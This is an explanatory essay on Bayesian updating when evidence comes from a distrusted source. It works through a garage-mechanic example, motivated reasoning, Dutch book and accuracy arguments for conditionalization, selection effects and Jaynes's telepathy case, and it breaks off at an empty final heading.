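# Bayesian updating as a standard for belief when sources are distrusted and evidence is unwelcome

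## Bayes' rule, distrusted sources and motivated reasoning

Bayesian updating is a method for revising how strongly someone believes something when new evidence arrives. It specifies how much the evidence should change her belief, given how strongly she held it before. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on probability was published in 1763, after his death. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, credits the modern version, in which probabilities measure strength of belief, to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed it independently between the world wars. Philosophers use the method as a standard for rational belief, and psychologists use it both to describe and to judge how people think.

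Bayes' rule is harder to apply when the evidence comes from someone the hearer does not trust. Suppose Ruth takes her car in for an oil change, and the mechanic measures her brake pads and correctly tells her that they are worn out. Ruth thinks this garage sells people repairs they don't need, so she pays for the oil change and drives home with her beliefs about the brakes unchanged. She is less well informed than she could have been, but whether she reasoned badly depends on why she didn't change her mind.

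### The rule and its vocabulary

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Let H be the proposition that Ruth's brake pads are worn out. Her credence in H before the mechanic speaks is her *prior*, which we will suppose is 0.3, and her credence in H after he speaks is her *posterior*.

*Conditionalization* is the rule that a person's new credence in a hypothesis should equal their old credence in it given the evidence they have learned. Suppose that on Monday, Ruth's credence that the pads are worn, given that the mechanic reports they are, is 0.46. When he reports this on Tuesday, her credence that they are worn should be 0.46. This holds only if she learns nothing else relevant. If she also notices him winking at a colleague, she has to take the wink into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents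 conditionalization as one of two core norms, alongside the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. Defenders of conditionalization argue that people who update in other ways expose themselves to sure betting losses or to needless inaccuracy.

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability that H is false:

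posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as a measure of how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. A ratio above 1 raises credence in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

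The posterior depends on both the prior and the likelihood ratio, and it is easy to overlook one of them. In an example from Rescorla, John takes a blood test for a disease that 2.5% of people have. The test is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the person is ill. A positive result is therefore 19 times as probable if John is ill as if he is well. But his prior odds of being ill were 1 to 39, so his posterior odds are 19 to 39, a credence of about 0.33, and he is still probably healthy.

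### The report and the fact reported

At the garage, Ruth learns only that the mechanic *said* her brake pads are worn out. If she took off a wheel, measured the pads herself and found them worn, her credence in H would rise to nearly 1 and her opinion of the garage would hardly matter. As things stand, she has to conditionalize on the mechanic's statement, so she needs the likelihood ratio for that statement.

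Suppose she thinks the mechanic would report worn pads with probability 0.8 if they were worn and 0.4 if they were fine. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Her prior odds were 0.3 / 0.7, or 3 to 7. Doubling them gives 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 0.46. She ought to be noticeably more worried, even though she thinks the mechanic invents faults in four sound cars out of ten. She can still truthfully say she doesn't believe him, since 0.46 is under a half, so someone who asked her only for a yes or a no would conclude that the report had no effect.

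Now suppose she thinks the garage tells every customer that the brakes are worn. The report is then equally probable whether H is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule requires her credence to stay at 0.3.

An *anti-reliable source* is more likely to assert a claim when it is false than when it is true. A rival bidder at a car auction might be one, if he complains of bad brakes mostly when the car is sound and he wants to buy it cheaply. If he would complain with probability 0.4 when the brakes are bad and 0.8 when they are good, the likelihood ratio is one half, and his complaint should lower a credence of 0.3 that the brakes are bad to about 0.18. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe the same response to a known liar, whose assertion of a claim makes its opposite more probable.

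People say "I don't trust him" in all of these cases, although one calls for a small rise in credence, another for no change and another for a fall. Ignoring a person altogether is correct only when the ratio is exactly 1, which is a rather specific belief to hold about anyone.

The ratio also depends on how the speaker chooses what to report, even when every word is true. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both possibilities equally probable at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The essay's answer to how confident the listener should now be that the coin favours heads is that it could be almost anything. The arithmetic bears this out:

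- If the speaker had agreed beforehand to report on those three flips whatever they showed, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.89.
- If the speaker picks three heads at random to mention whenever there are at least three, the credence rises only to about 0.59.
- If the speaker reports every head, the silence about the other seven flips means seven tails, and the credence drops to about 0.06.

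The announcement and the truth about the three flips are the same each time. Only the listener's belief about the process that produced the announcement differs.

Ruth will seldom know exactly how honest her mechanic is. Hahn and colleagues model this uncertainty by giving the hearer a credence that the source is reliable and averaging over the cases where it is and isn't. *Reliability* here means how strongly a source's reports depend on the truth of what it reports. The figures of 0.8 and 0.4 could have come from such an average. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.4 that the mechanic always reports correctly, and credence 0.6 that he tells two customers in three that their pads are worn, whatever the pads' condition. If the pads are worn, the probability of the report is 0.4 + (0.6 × 2/3) = 0.8. If they are fine, it is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. If her credence in his honesty were just 0.1, the ratio of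 the two probabilities would fall to about 1.17 and her posterior would be 0.33. If it were 0.9, the ratio would be 14.5 and her posterior would be 0.86.

In this model, evidence that reaches someone through a partly reliable source can change her belief only by a limited amount, however strong the evidence is. If the mechanic mentions a laboratory analysis that could not possibly be wrong, Ruth has still only heard him mention it and hasn't seen it herself. If an honest mechanic and a dishonest one would mention it as readily as they would mention worn pads, the ratio is still no more than 2. Hahn and colleagues plot this limit for a source with a 0.6 chance of being reliable. As the reported evidence gets stronger, the hearer's credence levels off below certainty, whereas with a fully reliable source it would rise almost to 1. Adding better studies may therefore do little to persuade an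 audience that doubts the person describing them.

Ruth also needs a prior view of this mechanic. A *hyperprior* is a prior over the quantities that govern other priors or likelihoods, such as how reliable a kind of source tends to be. A driver who walks into a garage for the first time already has some idea of how often garages invent faults, perhaps from a cousin's stories, and that idea determines how much weight she gives to the first thing the mechanic tells her.

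### Distrust, a strong prior and a wish

Distrust is one reason to reject evidence, and a strong prior is another. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines several people reading the same study, whose result is three times as probable if humans are the main cause of climate change as if they are not. Daphne's probability that humans are the main cause rises from 33% to 60%, and Rita's rises from 1% to 3%. Both gave the study the same weight, and neither distrusted it. Daphne now thinks humans are probably the main cause, but Rita's view has changed so little that she looks as if she had never read the study. Kahan adds Ron, who came across the study years ago and has already taken it into account, so reading it again should not change his belief at all.

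*Motivated reasoning* means forming or keeping a belief because one wants it to be true or because it suits one's identity, rather than because of the evidence. Psychologists distinguish accuracy goals, the desire to get the answer right, from directional goals, the desire to reach a particular answer. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reserve the term for cases where directional goals dominate. In their example, a coffee drinker who hears of a new study on the harms of coffee may resist it because it spoils her enjoyment, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. They consider it unsettled whether motives like enjoyment ever lead to motivated reasoning unless identity is also involved.

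These reasons are hard for an observer to tell apart. Three drivers might each doubt the same mechanic when he says their brakes need repair. Ruth thinks he tells every customer the same thing. Paul trusts him, but another garage checked Paul's brakes last month and found them fine. Ines has no complaint against the mechanic and no recent inspection, but she has booked a holiday and can't pay for both the holiday and the repair.

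| Driver | Reason for doubt | Prior | Likelihood ratio used | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Distrust | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Paul | Strong prior | 0.05 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Ines | Wish | 0.30 | 1 (8 if the repair were free) | 0.30 |

All three drive off thinking their brakes are probably fine, and all three would give the same number if asked. Asking before and after the conversation would pick out Paul, whose credence has jumped from 0.05 to 0.30, but it would not separate Ruth from Ines. Asking for their reasons might not either, since Ines may well say that garages can't be trusted, and sincerely believe it. Changing the price would separate them, though not cleanly. If the garage offered to do the work for free, Ines's credence would rise to about 0.77. Ruth would have no reason to change hers unless the offer changed her mind about the garage, which it might, because a free repair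 removes the motive for lying.

Experiments on motivated reasoning usually assign people at random to read evidence for one conclusion or for the opposite one, then compare how members of different political groups rate it. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, object that this randomizes which evidence people see but not what they want to be true. Evidence that suits a reader's politics usually fits her prior beliefs as well, so a harsh rating of unwelcome evidence could come from her desires or from those beliefs.

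Ines may be following Bayes' rule too, like Ruth and Paul. As Kahan points out, the theorem specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not where the ratio comes from. Ines used a ratio of 1 and multiplied her prior odds by it correctly. Whether she violated conditionalization depends on when her wish to avoid paying for repairs affected her judgment. If her credence that the pads were worn, conditional on the mechanic reporting it, was 0.77 that morning, and she abandoned that figure once she saw the bill, she broke the rule. If years of not wanting to pay for repairs had already led her to think of garages as crooked, her credences before and after the report may be consistent with the rule, and any fault would be in how she came to distrust garages.

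Kahan's remedy is to require that the ratio come from criteria aimed at the truth, independent of what the person already believes or would like to believe. *Confirmation bias*, which is seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, also fails this test. His example is a man so sure that humans are not warming the climate that he takes a contrary report from the US National Academy of Sciences as proof that its members lack expertise. The requirement rules out Ines's reasoning, but it may be too strict. An astonishing claim is some reason to doubt the person who makes it, and a model in which trust depends partly on the message can allow for that doubt even when no wish is involved.

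Distrust is also a convenient excuse, and "Read the Sequences" warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. A person annoyed by a contrary argument has usually already heard the best arguments for her own side. She therefore has no reason to suppose that the speaker withheld more facts in her favour, and the fact she was given still counts as evidence.

### How one should update and how people do

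Whether Ruth ought to have updated her belief is a normative question, separate from the descriptive question of whether people in her position do, and by how much. Rescorla separates the use of Bayesian methods to evaluate an ideal reasoner from their use to describe actual minds, and notes that the two uses have not been equally well received. From the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected cases in which people depart from the rules, such as estimates of a distance that drift towards a number picked at random. Many theorists concluded that the rules describe actual reasoning poorly, though they might still be right about how people should reason. Descriptive models have since revived, partly because a mind can come close to the rules without following them exactly.

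The descriptive question partly depends on the normative one, because a researcher who calls a pattern of belief biased needs some account of what an unbiased person would have believed. Hahn and Harris (2014) show how easily people misjudge this by intuition. A wish can affect which evidence a person gathers, how she weighs it, or only what she tells the experimenter. In their review of decades of laboratory work, Hahn and Harris found little sign that wanting an outcome directly raises people's estimates of its probability. Outside the laboratory, apparent wishful thinking often came from assessing a lopsided set of facts fairly. Ines, for example, might never distort what the mechanic says, but still avoid the garage until the holiday is over.

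The hard normative question is which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability and whatever else coherence requires. On their view, Ruth does nothing wrong even if her low opinion of garages has no particular basis, provided she updates from it consistently. Objective Bayesians think a prior should also be free of bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. They would ask what reason Ruth has to distrust this garage, or garages in general.

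## Theoretical arguments for Bayesian updating and the conditions they need

Bayesians who disagree about priors still mostly agree that a person should revise her credences by conditionalization. They have tried to show that anyone who plans to revise them differently will lose money, hold less accurate beliefs or make worse decisions. These arguments usually assume that the reasoner knows what she has learned and how it reached her, but someone listening to a source she distrusts may be unsure about both.

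### Bets that lose however things turn out

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee she loses money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* starts with a simple example. If someone has credence 0.51 that a claim is true and 0.51 that it is false, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is false. She spends $1.02 and collects $1 either way.

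Her credences break the laws of probability at a single moment. The philosopher David Lewis found a similar argument about changes in credence over time, which Paul Teller published in 1973. It applies to Ines, who can't afford both a holiday and a brake repair. Suppose that on the morning of her visit she thinks the mechanic would report worn pads with probability 0.8 if they were worn and 0.1 if they were fine. Her prior credence that they are worn is 0.30, so she gives this report a probability of 0.31, and her credence that the pads are worn, given the report, is 0.77. But she can predict that once she hears the report and sees the bill, her credence will still be 0.30.

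A bookmaker who knows all this, and knows no more than she does about the brakes, can offer her bets at prices she considers fair:

- In the morning he sells her, for 77 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the pads are worn. He will refund the price if the mechanic doesn't report worn pads.
- He also sells her, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays 47 cents if the mechanic does report worn pads.
- If the report comes, he buys from her, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the pads are worn.

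| Ines's gain or loss, in cents | No report | Report, pads worn | Report, pads fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77-cent ticket | 0 | +23 | −77 |
| 15-cent ticket | −15 | +32 | +32 |
| Ticket she sells | 0 | −70 | +30 |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The 15-cent ticket only spreads the loss across both outcomes. Without it, Ines would lose 47 cents if the mechanic reported worn pads and nothing if he didn't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the agent overreacts. She plans to move to 0.6 when her conditional credence is 0.5, and she loses two cents in every case. A bookmaker can construct bets like these against any plan that departs from conditionalization, whether the agent trusts too much or too little.

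But the bookmaker needs a plan to bet against. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains that someone who chooses her new credence only after learning the evidence, without a rule fixed in advance, is not exposed to a Dutch book. If nobody could predict in the morning what Ines would believe in the afternoon, the bookmaker wouldn't know which tickets to sell her. The argument also treats a credence as a price at which a person will bet. Rescorla notes that some theorists question whether exposure to a sure loss is a sign of irrationality.

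### Accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, gave an argument based on how close credences come to the truth, not on betting. One common measure of this, the Brier score, squares the difference between a credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.77 scores 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.59 if it is false.

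The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that a person whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any others she might adopt. In the morning, Ines can work out how well she would do after a report of worn pads. Her probability that the pads are worn, given such a report, is 0.77. Her expected score is 0.17 if she plans to move to 0.77 and 0.40 if she plans to stay at 0.30. Greaves and Wallace proved in general that a plan to conditionalize has better expected accuracy than any other plan, judged by a person's present credences.

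Ines might ask why her morning credences should settle this. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, looked for a result that doesn't depend on any particular prior. They score a strategy, which is a prior plus a plan for updating it, by adding together its inaccuracy before and after the evidence arrives. They found that for every strategy that doesn't conditionalize, there is a conditionalizing strategy that scores better in every possible state of the world.

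The table below shows one strategy that beats Ines's. It uses Brier scores for her three morning credences and for her credence in worn pads after a report. The table omits the score after no report because both strategies respond identically in that case.

| | Ines's strategy | A better strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Morning credence in "report, pads worn" | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Morning credence in "report, pads fine" | 0.07 | 0.16 |
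| Morning credence in "no report" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Credence in worn pads after a report | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Score if report, pads worn | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| Score if report, pads fine | 1.49 | 1.44 |
| Score if no report | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The better strategy puts Ines at 0.48 after the report, not 0.77, because it has her trust the mechanic much less in the morning. She could remove the inconsistency by believing him in the afternoon or by never having thought so highly of him.

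Pettigrew and Briggs accept this limit. They compare it to buying cinema tickets on Saturday morning and selling them to a friend that afternoon at a small loss. The buyer would certainly have done better never to buy them, but changing one's mind about an evening out isn't irrational. Similarly, their theorem counts against the combination of Ines's prior and her plan, but it doesn't follow that she must move to 0.77 once she has the prior. They also concede that a sceptic could insist that only accuracy at a given moment matters, and they aren't sure how to settle that dispute.

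### The value of free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the person will conditionalize on it and then choose the action with the highest expected value under her new credences. This holds for evidence from distrusted sources too.

Suppose new brake pads cost Ruth $300, and driving on worn ones will ruin the brake discs and cost her $800. As before, her prior that the pads are worn is 0.30, and the probability of a report of worn pads is 0.8 if they are worn and 0.4 if they are fine. If she decides without hearing the report, her best choice is to drive on, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $800 = $240.

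If she listens, she has a 0.52 chance of hearing that the pads are worn. Her credence that they are worn would then be 0.46 and driving on would cost $369 on average, so she would pay the $300. If she doesn't hear that they are worn, her credence would fall to 0.125 and she would drive on at an expected cost of $100. Listening therefore has an overall expected cost of $204, which is $36 less than not listening, even though she distrusts him.

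The proof uses the fact that Ruth can always ignore what she hears and drive on, which still costs $240 on average. Choosing the best action for each message therefore costs no more than that on average, and it costs less if at least one possible message would lead her to a better choice. If the mechanic's reports had nothing to do with the pads, listening would neither lower nor raise her expected cost.

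Good took conditionalization for granted, but in 1976 Peter Brown turned Good's reasoning into an argument for it. As Pettigrew and Briggs summarize Brown's result, planning to conditionalize maximizes expected utility whatever the options, and any rival plan does strictly worse on some set of options.

Evidence that costs no money may still not be "free" in the sense Good's theorem requires. If Ines would spend her whole holiday worrying about the brakes, the news would hurt her even if she did nothing about it, so the theorem doesn't require her to go to the garage. But her worry is no excuse for disbelieving the mechanic once she has heard him.

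### Knowing what one has learned

These arguments usually assume that the propositions a person might learn form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and that she is certain that whatever she learns is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, showed that the accuracy argument of Greaves and Wallace fails without these assumptions. In her example, someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without the listener learning it. Treating "the radio is reporting rain in Singapore" as the evidence doesn't fully solve the problem, since the listener might hear only static during the report.

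Schoenfield proved that, in general, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned P, instead of on P itself. The two rules give the same result when a person is certain that she will learn P if and only if P is true.

Ruth would violate both assumptions if she took "the pads are worn" as what she learned at the garage. The pads could be worn without the mechanic saying so, and he could say they were worn when they were fine. But "he reported worn pads" and "he didn't report worn pads" form a partition, and she normally knows which happened. So the accuracy argument supports treating his statement as the evidence, as the garage calculations did.

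Schoenfield's rule requires a person to be certain of what she has learned, but some philosophers, known as externalists, think that people can be mistaken or unsure about their own evidence. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, observes that both Lewis's betting argument and the accuracy argument seem to rule out such uncertainty. The assumption that one never becomes certain of a falsehood may be easier to give up. Pettigrew (2020) credits Rescorla with a Dutch book argument that works without this assumption, and extends the accuracy-dominance argument in the same way.

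A source's report can be evidence about whether the source is reliable. Gallow (2018) illustrates this in *Updating for Externalists* with a case in which the distrusted source is the reasoner's own sense of taste. A diner bites into a pear, and her companion may have slipped her a drug that scrambles her sense of taste. Under a rule Gallow proposed in 2014, her credence that she took the drug would stay the same whatever she tasted. Gallow now counts this against the rule. If the pear had one chance in a million of being sour, and the chance of the drug was one half, a sour taste should make her very confident that she took the drug.

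### How the evidence was selected

A listener also needs to ask why she received this piece of evidence and not another. In a game that Gallow describes, Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups and a player guesses cup 2. Bonnie then lifts one of the other two cups, choosing one she knows is empty. If the player merely crosses off that cup and divides her credence equally between the remaining two, her credence in cup 2 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2, whether Bonnie lifts cup 1 or cup 3. The player can therefore be sure, before Bonnie lifts anything, that her credence will rise to 1/2.

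This violates the *martingale property*, which requires a Bayesian's present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later. Gallow borrows an example from the philosopher Salow to show how someone could exploit the mistake. A woman who would like to think she is popular asks a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if she is, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between the other two cups. The friend then reveals an empty cup other than cup 2. If she updates naively, her credence that she is popular rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and repeating the game raises it to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9, whether or not she is popular.

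Free evidence can now harm her. When her probability for cup 2 is 1/3, she would refuse to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the ball is there. After the reveal she would buy the ticket and lose about 7 cents on average.

The player has to consider how probable it was that Bonnie would lift cup 1. If the ball is under cup 2, Bonnie can lift either of the others, and we'll assume she lifts cup 1 half the time. If the ball is under cup 3, she has to lift cup 1. She is therefore twice as likely to lift cup 1 if the ball is under cup 3 as if it is under cup 2, so the player should have credence 1/3 in cup 2 and 2/3 in cup 3. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure, with a game-show host opening a losing door that the contestant didn't choose. The contestant should switch doors, because her first pick still has only a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize.

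Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), studied when a person can safely cross off the possibilities a message excludes and ignore how the message came about. This is safe when the message was equally probable in every state of the world that it leaves open, a condition statisticians call *coarsening at random*. Bonnie's game fails this condition because she lifts cup 1 with probability 1/2 in one of the remaining states and 1 in the other.

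Someone reading research paid for by an interested party faces the same difficulty. Suppose a firm runs ten trials of a drug and publishes one positive result if it has any. Each trial comes out positive with probability 0.5 if the drug works and 0.05 if it is useless. A reader who treats the published trial as the only one will use a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. But what she has learned is that the firm had at least one positive result to publish:

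- If the drug works, the probability of this is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999.
- If the drug is useless, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.401.

The correct ratio is about 2.5, even if the reader has no doubts about how the firm ran the trial. The table shows how the ratio depends on the number of trials, for a reader whose prior that the drug works is 0.20.

| Trials run | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the drug works |
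|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.21 |

With fifty trials, even a useless drug would almost certainly produce a publishable result, so a publication is very weak evidence that the drug works. If the firm published nothing, that would be very strong evidence against the drug. Even with ten trials, the firm is about 600 times as likely to publish nothing if the drug is useless as it is if the drug works.

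If the reader doesn't know how many trials the firm ran, and thinks one and ten equally likely, she should average the probabilities of publication, not the two ratios. The average probability of publication is about 0.75 if the drug works and 0.23 if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 3.3 and raises her credence that the drug works to 0.45. Her credence that the firm ran ten trials should also rise, from 0.5 to 0.79, because a firm that runs ten trials is more likely to get a result to publish.

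She can only do this if she considered selective publication in the first place. In an essay, the blogger nostalgebraist (2017) criticizes the idea that Bayesian methods are the one correct way to reason. In a debate over the essay, a participant recommended giving some credence from the start to the possibility that an adversary is choosing what one sees, so that evidence can raise that credence over time.

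### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalization makes a person certain of her evidence, but people often come away from an experience only somewhat more confident of something. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for these cases. If experience changes someone's credence in E to q, her new credence in H should be

new credence in H = q × (old credence in H given E) + (1 − q) × (old credence in H given not-E)

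Suppose Ruth gets the mechanic's verdict in a crackling voicemail and has credence 0.7 that he said the pads were worn. Her credence that they are worn would be 0.46 if he said so and 0.125 if he didn't, so Jeffrey's rule gives her a credence of 0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.125, or about 0.36. The 0.7 here comes from how the recording sounded.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine how much to believe a distrusted source, because it takes the new credence q as an input. Suppose the mechanic says the pads are worn and Ruth doesn't entirely believe him, so she treats "the pads are worn" as uncertain evidence and gives it some middling credence. Ruth could choose 0.46 and Ines could choose 0.30, and both would be consistent with the rule. To justify 0.46, Ruth would have to consider how probable the mechanic's report was if the pads were worn and if they were fine, and in doing so she would already have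 conditionalized on the report. Some theorists have instead proposed separate axioms for updating with limited trust.

Jeffrey's rule also assumes *rigidity*, meaning that the experience changes a person's credence in E without changing her credences in other things given E. The rule goes wrong when this assumption fails. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) derive Bayesian norms from the aim of minimizing inaccuracy and find that Jeffrey's rule violates that aim unless one assumes rigidity.

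A report from a distrusted source breaks this condition. Ruth's figures of 0.8 and 0.4 were averages over two possibilities, that the mechanic is honest (credence 0.4) and that he is dishonest and ignores the pads (credence 0.6). If she moves her credence in worn pads to 0.46 and applies Jeffrey's rule, her credence in his honesty stays at 0.4, because she considered his honesty independent of the state of her pads. Conditionalizing on his report also gives 0.46 for worn pads, but it lowers her credence in his honesty to 0.23, because an honest mechanic had only a 0.3 chance of reporting worn pads and a dishonest one had a 2/3 chance.

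### Missing hypotheses

Ruth's calculation includes only two hypotheses, that the mechanic is always right and that he ignores the condition of the pads. Suppose two friends with brand-new pads visit the garage and the mechanic tells both of them that their pads are worn. He isn't always right, so all of Ruth's credence moves to the hypothesis that he ignores the pads, and she stops listening to him. But perhaps he is honest but has a badly calibrated gauge. His reports would then still depend on the condition of the pads, and if he ever told her they were fine, she should be very reassured. Conditionalization can't lead her to this explanation, because it only moves credence among hypotheses that already have some.

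She could reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of". That stops her from becoming certain too early, but she has no likelihood ratio for it because she can't say how probable the mechanic's reports would be if it were true. If the gauge occurs to her later, she has to shift some credence to it from elsewhere. Conditionalization doesn't determine how much, since she hasn't learned a new fact about the garage.

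nostalgebraist makes a related objection. Real reasoners know many logical connections between claims without having worked through them, so they can't assign a consistent probability to every claim at once. In an example from the debate, someone has credence 0.98 that California will be a US state in 2100 and 0.98 that the United States will exist then, and treats the two as independent. On noticing that the first implies the second, she rules out the impossible combination. Her credence in the first claim becomes 0.9796 and in the second 0.9996.

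A defender thought this showed Bayesian updating working well. nostalgebraist replied that the starting credences had never been anyone's real opinion, and tried longer chains of claims, in which each claim implies the next. If ten claims each start at a credence of 0.7, this procedure raises the credence in the last one to 0.99988 using only the implications between them.

Another participant agreed that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of knowledge, but defended its use as a check. A person who notices that her credences violate the rules knows that something in them needs attention, even if she lacks the time and memory to fix everything. I think this is the stronger position for judging distrust, but it is a weaker standard than the theorems suggest, because Ruth can update flawlessly and still mistake an error for a lie.

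### Whether earlier credences bind later ones

Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos attack the rule itself in *Against Conditionalization* (1990). They argue that a person needs only deductive logic to avoid a Dutch book. If Ines can see that a set of tickets is bound to lose money, she can refuse to buy it, whatever her credences are. They also object to holding people to conditional credences they adopted earlier, because someone may reasonably decide, after seeing the evidence, that she had misjudged what it would mean.

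Defenders of the betting argument can grant that nobody has to bet. On their view, the sure loss only illustrates a conflict in Ines's valuations. In the morning she considers 77 cents a fair price for a ticket that she already plans to sell for 30 cents in exactly the circumstances where the ticket counts. The accuracy arguments avoid the issue, since refusing to bet doesn't make a belief more accurate.

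The objection about changing one's mind is harder to answer, and Pettigrew and Briggs largely concede it with their cinema example. Maher (1992) takes a middle position in *Diachronic Rationality*. He rejects the Dutch book argument for *reflection*, the principle that present credences should match the average of expected future ones, and denies that rationality requires reflection. But he argues that actually making changes that violate the principle is irrational under suitable conditions, and he treats conditionalization as a special case.

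Much depends on whether Ines could have predicted the change. If she reconsiders the garage once, after noticing something about it that she had overlooked, the arguments for conditionalization give little reason to fault her. But if she reconsiders the reliability of every source that brings expensive news, and never of one that brings good news, she is following a policy, whether or not she admits it, and someone who knew her well could bet against it.

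### What the arguments require of someone who distrusts a source

These arguments require Ruth to express her distrust of the mechanic as probabilities that he would say various things, or say nothing, if the pads were worn and if they were fine. They don't require her to trust him, and they don't determine how much she should distrust him. She should conditionalize on the fact that he, with his habits and motives, made this report, and update her opinion of him as well as of the pads.

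She also can't discount just one of his messages. If he is equally likely to report worn pads whether they are worn or fine, he is also equally likely to stay silent in both cases, so his silence shouldn't reassure her. With her actual figures, a report raises her probability from 0.30 to 0.46, and silence lowers it to 0.125. These average to 0.30 when weighted by their probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, as the martingale property requires.

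Ines fails this test. She plans to stay at 0.30 if the mechanic reports worn pads, but to conditionalize and drop to 0.09 if he doesn't. So before he looks at the car, she already expects to end up at about 0.15 on average, half her present credence.

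## Mathematical models of a source that may be mistaken or lying

A report from a distrusted source should normally change what a person believes, but it may change her opinion of the source more than her opinion of the claim. The mechanic's report, for example, made Ruth more worried about her brakes but less confident of his honesty. More general models show when a report should make a person more confident in the claim, when it should make her less confident, and how two people can hear the same reports and disagree more afterwards.

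### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). According to a book published in 1954, a woman named Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy in 37,100 trials. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in five, or about 7,420 times, with a standard deviation of 77. Mrs Stewart was reportedly right 9,410 times, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

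Jaynes first compares the hypothesis that she was guessing with the hypothesis that telepathy let her identify a card with probability 0.2536, the success rate in the report. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable on the second hypothesis. Jaynes's prior odds for telepathy were one to ten billion, but with a likelihood ratio this large the prior hardly matters. The posterior probability of telepathy would start with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

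Jaynes still didn't believe it. He hadn't watched Mrs Stewart guess any cards, and knew only that someone had reported the results. The experimenters might have kept poor records, or left out the days when she did badly, or invented the whole thing. She might have used a small mirror that nobody noticed. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent mistakes, and thinks one could list perhaps a hundred.

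Suppose a reader starts with credence 0.001 that deception occurred, and thinks deception would be about as likely as real telepathy to produce the reported score. The table shows what she should believe as the score becomes less likely to arise by chance.

| Likelihood ratio of the score against chance | Credence in deception | Credence in telepathy |
|---|---|---|
| No score yet | 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion |
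| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 million | 0.999 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10¹³⁶ | almost 1 | 1 in 10 million |

A better score is evidence against chance, but it can't distinguish telepathy from deception. Deception started out ten million times as probable as telepathy, and that ratio stays the same however well Mrs Stewart does. More trials of the same kind would therefore never persuade this reader of telepathy. The researchers would have to rule out forms of deception until those that remained were together less probable than telepathy.

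Jaynes had himself been a distrusted source. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for analysing signals that improved on the resolution of older methods by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement. Many people found it more probable that the two were charlatans than that the claim was true. Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and people eventually accepted it.

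Someone who reasons this way can still be wrong. Jaynes recalls that when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle, France, in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. In Mrs Stewart's case, however, later investigators found further evidence of deception.

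### Why views may diverge

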